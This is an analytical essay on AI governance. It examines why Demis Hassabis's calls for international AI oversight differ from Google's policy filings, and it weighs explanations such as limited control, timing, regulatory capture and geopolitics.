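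People at Google have had a larger part in the work than Hassabis has. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues lists James Manyika, who had co-chaired the UN advisory body that recommended a panel, as an informal reviewer in a personal capacity. It also lists Google DeepMind as an industry reviewer, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Reviewers could suggest changes, but the writers decided what to keep.

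The UN panel's 40 experts, listed in the UN's *Panel Members*, include Joëlle Barral, who leads research on AI and health care at Hassabis's laboratory, Google DeepMind. She too serves in a personal capacity, so her membership gives the panel some knowledge of how a frontier laboratory works but does not commit Google to share its data or accept the panel's findings.

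## Why the man and the company differ

Hassabis wanted an international body to eventually audit AI developers, but Google never called for one in its main policy papers. There are four plausible explanations. He may not control Google's policy. He and the company may have had different periods in mind. The proposal may do Google little harm, or even help it. Or he may have changed his plans as relations between countries worsened.

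### Sincere, but not in charge

Sebastian Mallaby, whose book *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is about Hassabis and DeepMind, interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and spoke to about a hundred other people. At a launch event transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, he said of Hassabis's concern for safety, "He means it." He also argued that the head of an AI laboratory has little power to make AI safe, because one careful company achieves little if its competitors are careless. He therefore wanted governments to set standards for all of them, and he told Chatham House in September 2026 that the sooner they regulated AI, the better.

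That argument is about competition between laboratories and does not show that Hassabis disagreed with Google's policy staff. DeepMind's long attempt to win independence from Google is better evidence of a conflict inside the company.

In the year before the 2014 sale, DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create, according to 9to5Google, which cited the magazine *1843*. The board's members were secret, but all three founders were rumoured to be on it. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for more autonomy. They suggested a non-profit legal structure, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI, according to The Verge Today. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out among the other options. Google ended the talks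 in late April 2021, and a board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

Hassabis's worry about a single company controlling AGI therefore predates the *Guardian* interview, and he and his colleagues pressed it on Google, their employer. This is evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence that he wanted outside inspectors, because an independent DeepMind with its founders on the ethics board would still have been judging itself.

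Building AGI takes computing power that only a few companies have, and Perrigo (2025), in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame*, thought this also gave Google more leverage over Hassabis "than he might like to admit". As an example, he cited Google's promise to Hassabis, when it bought DeepMind, not to use the lab's technology for military purposes. The promise lapsed after several reorganisations, and Google now sells AI services to the American and Israeli armed forces, among others. Perrigo asked what else Hassabis might give up once AGI was within reach.

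When Perrigo suggested that he had compromised for the chance to build AGI, Hassabis replied, "No, I don't think so." He said the world had become more dangerous and companies like his needed to work with governments. Two months earlier, he had signed the blog post announcing that Google's AI principles no longer ruled out weapons. Because he defended the change in public, the episode is weaker evidence that he lacked control than it would be if he had fought the change and lost.

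Hassabis's lack of control over Google's policy probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because his record is also mixed at Google DeepMind, where he does have control. The laboratory published a safety framework and let outsiders test its models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a model card and made some of its precautions depend on what competitors did.

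Hassabis did more in private. By Mallaby's account, he suggested to Rishi Sunak in 2023 that Britain should host an AI safety conference and invite the Chinese. That conference became the Bletchley summit. Hassabis also encouraged governments to set up AI safety institutes, and a DeepMind scientist left to become chief scientist of the British one. Mallaby thought Hassabis would rather choose his moments and work behind the scenes than have a public stand-off, and contrasted this with Dario Amodei's dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and it labelled his company a supply chain risk.

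Hassabis never publicly criticised a Google filing. This could be because he preferred to persuade people in private, because he agreed with the filings, or because he never read them.

### Light rules now, institutions later

Hassabis may have been describing how AI should eventually be overseen, while Google's policy staff were responding to pending bills. He came closest to giving this explanation himself in August 2024, when he put updated sector rules first and a joint project last. Google's requests fit the first stage and do not rule out the joint project.

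In October 2026, two months after giving up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind, Hassabis still sounded like the company. He spoke of striking the right balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). Pichai had asked for much the same thing in Paris the year before.

If Hassabis and Google differ only on timing, we would expect Google to ask for stricter oversight as AGI gets closer. It has done so once, when it went from opposing checkpoints on model development in March 2025 to proposing FARO, an industry-funded regulator, in June 2026. However, Google justified FARO by what models could already do in cybersecurity and biology, and it did not describe a later international stage.

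The timetable is a bigger difficulty. President Eisenhower proposed the agency that became the IAEA in December 1953, and it came into being three years and seven months later, in July 1957. In May 2026 Hassabis thought AGI was four years away or less. If governments started work on an AI agency in January 2027 and took as long, it would open in August 2030, after he expected AGI to arrive. Like the IAEA, it might then need years more before it could inspect much.

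Anyone who wants such an agency to be working when AGI arrives would therefore have to start almost at once. The first steps could be modest, such as negotiating who would belong or agreeing what inspectors could see without learning a company's secrets. Google does not call for any of these steps in its main policy papers. By the spring of 2026 Hassabis was saying the industry was in the latter stages of building AGI, so by his own account "later" had arrived. The explanation fits 2023 and 2024 well, but it fits less well with each year since.

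### A cheap proposal, or a profitable one

On 29 October 2023, five days after the *Guardian* interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on X of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. He warned that if fears of catastrophe led governments to ban open research, a few companies would end up controlling AI.

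Hassabis told CNBC that he "pretty much" disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He described three kinds of risk: immediate harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by people with bad intentions, and the longer-term danger of AGI itself. He wanted governments to start discussing them well before the worst dangers arrived. He answered the accusation of scaremongering better than that of capture, because rules against a real danger can still favour the companies that helped to write them. LeCun had a commercial interest too, since Meta was giving away the weights of its models and restrictions on open release would have hurt it more than Google.

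The proposal in the *Guardian* would have been a poor means of regulatory capture. A scientific panel and a research laboratory cannot keep a competitor out of the market, and Hassabis put off the IAEA counterpart, the only body that might have done so, until "one day". Google's lobbying at the time is also evidence against capture. The company argued against a "Department of AI", whereas a company that wanted to shut out newcomers would have welcomed Altman's idea of a licensing agency. Google's trade associations then opposed or tried to soften the Californian and New York bills on frontier models.

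The charge fits better where a safety rule would match what Google already does. Hassabis believes that developers should keep the weights of the most powerful models private so that they can withdraw a model if it proves dangerous. Google does this, while Meta and DeepSeek had released theirs, as Perrigo pointed out. The safety argument may still be right, but a law requiring private weights would change little for Google and would stop the other two from distributing their models the way they had.

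#### The conditional pause

Robert Wright made a milder criticism in his newsletter on 23 January 2026, which *Hassabis on the future of AI* quotes. Hassabis had just told Emily Chang at Davos that he thought he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing. Wright called this "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the others to agree soon.

If *n* other developers each agree with probability *q*, independently of one another, the probability that they all agree and the promise takes effect is *q*^*n*. With five other developers and a 50% chance for each, that is about 3%. Chang had also asked only whether Hassabis would advocate a pause. Hassabis did not promise that Google would stop, and he may not have had the authority to.

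A conditional promise can still be useful. If pausing alone is pointless, "I will if you will" is the most that any sensible company can offer, and once every company has offered it, the condition is met. The developers' decisions are then no longer independent, and the 3% figure is too low. But for the promise to work, the companies have to settle whose agreement counts, what they would stop doing and who would check, all of which Hassabis left open at Davos. Wright's remark is therefore a fair comment on how little the answer committed Hassabis to, but it does not show that the answer was insincere.

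#### Who gains from a frontier label

The July 2026 plan carries a greater risk of regulatory capture than the 2023 proposal, because companies would need a pass to sell in the United States. If meeting the requirements cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $20 billion on AI, but 4% of a newcomer's $500 million. A month's delay may also matter more to a company with only one product.

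Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would spare most start-ups this cost, but how long it would protect them depends on the thresholds. If the standards body set some fixed thresholds for particular dangerous skills, so that older models could not escape testing, smaller developers would reach those thresholds as training became cheaper. If the computing cost of a given skill kept halving every eight months, a skill that costs $500 million to reach today would cost about $22 million in three years.

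So the change that would make the plan safer would also bring more small companies under it. Public money for their tests, or fees that rise with a developer's revenue, would ease the burden. The essay's plan relies on industry for most of the funding but doesn't specify how companies would divide it.

The plan could hurt Google's business, which also counts against the idea that it is an easy or self-serving proposal. Outside testers could keep Gemini off the American market, and the body might have to coordinate a slowdown that would hurt the leading companies most. Google's own version left out the slowdown and early direct tests and kept the parts that would burden the company least. That is some evidence about the company but little about Hassabis.

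### A worse political climate

Hassabis has offered this explanation himself. At the Paris summit in February 2025, he complained of declining cooperation and told Axios that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them. Two months later he said that American controls on chip exports to China were "fine", but he would prefer to avoid political choices that led to antagonism. He still thought safety was in everyone's interest.

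By June 2026 Hassabis was starting with the United States. He and Amodei proposed an American-led alliance on AI rules at a closed lunch with President Trump and other leaders at the G7. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada was in favour but that the lunch produced nothing binding. A month later Hassabis published his plan for the standards body.

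If politics caused the change, Hassabis should return to international institutions when US-Chinese relations improve, and the dates fit that explanation. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to begin a dialogue on AI, and three weeks later in Dublin he called for an international organisation to set standards. On 1 December he reposted a message from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called the regulation and governance of AI "very important", according to Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026). But he had stopped running Google DeepMind in August, and may have been speaking more freely because of his new job. An international summit is also an obvious place to call for international standards.

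Mallaby suggested at his book launch that countries with good AI safety institutes, such as Britain, Singapore and Japan, could start without the United States by drawing up a safety agenda that a later American government might adopt. This would have kept more of the 2023 proposal's international character, but it would have given those countries no control over the companies that build most frontier models. Mallaby conceded this limit when he said the approach would not achieve safety without the United States.

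Starting in Washington meant appealing to people with other priorities. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Mallaby described American policymakers as trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and argued that these aims conflict. An American testing body could help calm the public without giving up the aim of staying ahead of China. It would have been much harder to win support for an international inspectorate with Chinese members.

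Politics explains the change in Hassabis's proposals better than it explains the difference between him and Google. The company was already addressing its advice to "allies and partners" in May 2023, before Bletchley and the disappointments of 2025. Hassabis moved towards Google's position as the political climate worsened. He also cited a more dangerous world to justify dropping the ban on military work, a change that suited Google too. Commercial and political pressure would have pushed him in the same direction in both cases, so the timing alone cannot show which mattered more.

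### Evidence that would settle it

Several of these explanations can be true at once, partly because they concern different people. Hassabis could want inspectors but have no say over Google's filings, and Google may have tolerated his interviews because they did it no harm. He could then have turned to Washington because working through the UN did not look possible. This combination fits the public record best, though Google's motive is inferred from what it left out of its papers, not from anything its executives have said.

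Other combinations of these explanations are harder to defend. If Hassabis and Google agreed on light rules now and institutions later, they had no policy dispute for him to lose, so his lack of control over policy can't explain why their positions look different. The same proposal also can't be both too weak to bother Google and strict enough to shut out its competitors, although the 2023 version could be too weak and the 2026 version strict enough.

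| Evidence | What to look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Hassabis's comments on drafts of Google's submissions | If policy staff overruled him, he lacked control; if he approved the drafts, he and the company agreed |
| | Early drafts of the July 2026 essay | An international agency that he later cut to suit Washington would support the political explanation |
| Formal endorsement by Google | Support for a required pass, a slowdown power and an international agency to follow | The two differed mainly over timing |
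| Money for the standards body | Funding for several years that Google could not withdraw after a bad result | Google accepts a real cost |
| Support for a binding bill | Backing for tests before release, even without an override of state laws | Google wants more than a cheap gesture |

Internal documents would be the most useful evidence, but they are less likely than other kinds to appear soon. Court cases sometimes make them public, as when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman released emails in which OpenAI's founders discussed their rivalry with Google.

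The size of a payment from Google to the standards body would reveal little, because even $100 million a year is less than 0.1% of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026. It matters more whether Google could take the money back.

Google's support for a bill would be good evidence that it accepts binding limits, but would not by itself rule out regulatory capture, because a large company can also gain from a strict law. It would also matter whether Google asked for fees that small developers could afford and for independent people to set the thresholds. The Senate draft that would let the government stop a release would be an early test if Google takes a position on it.
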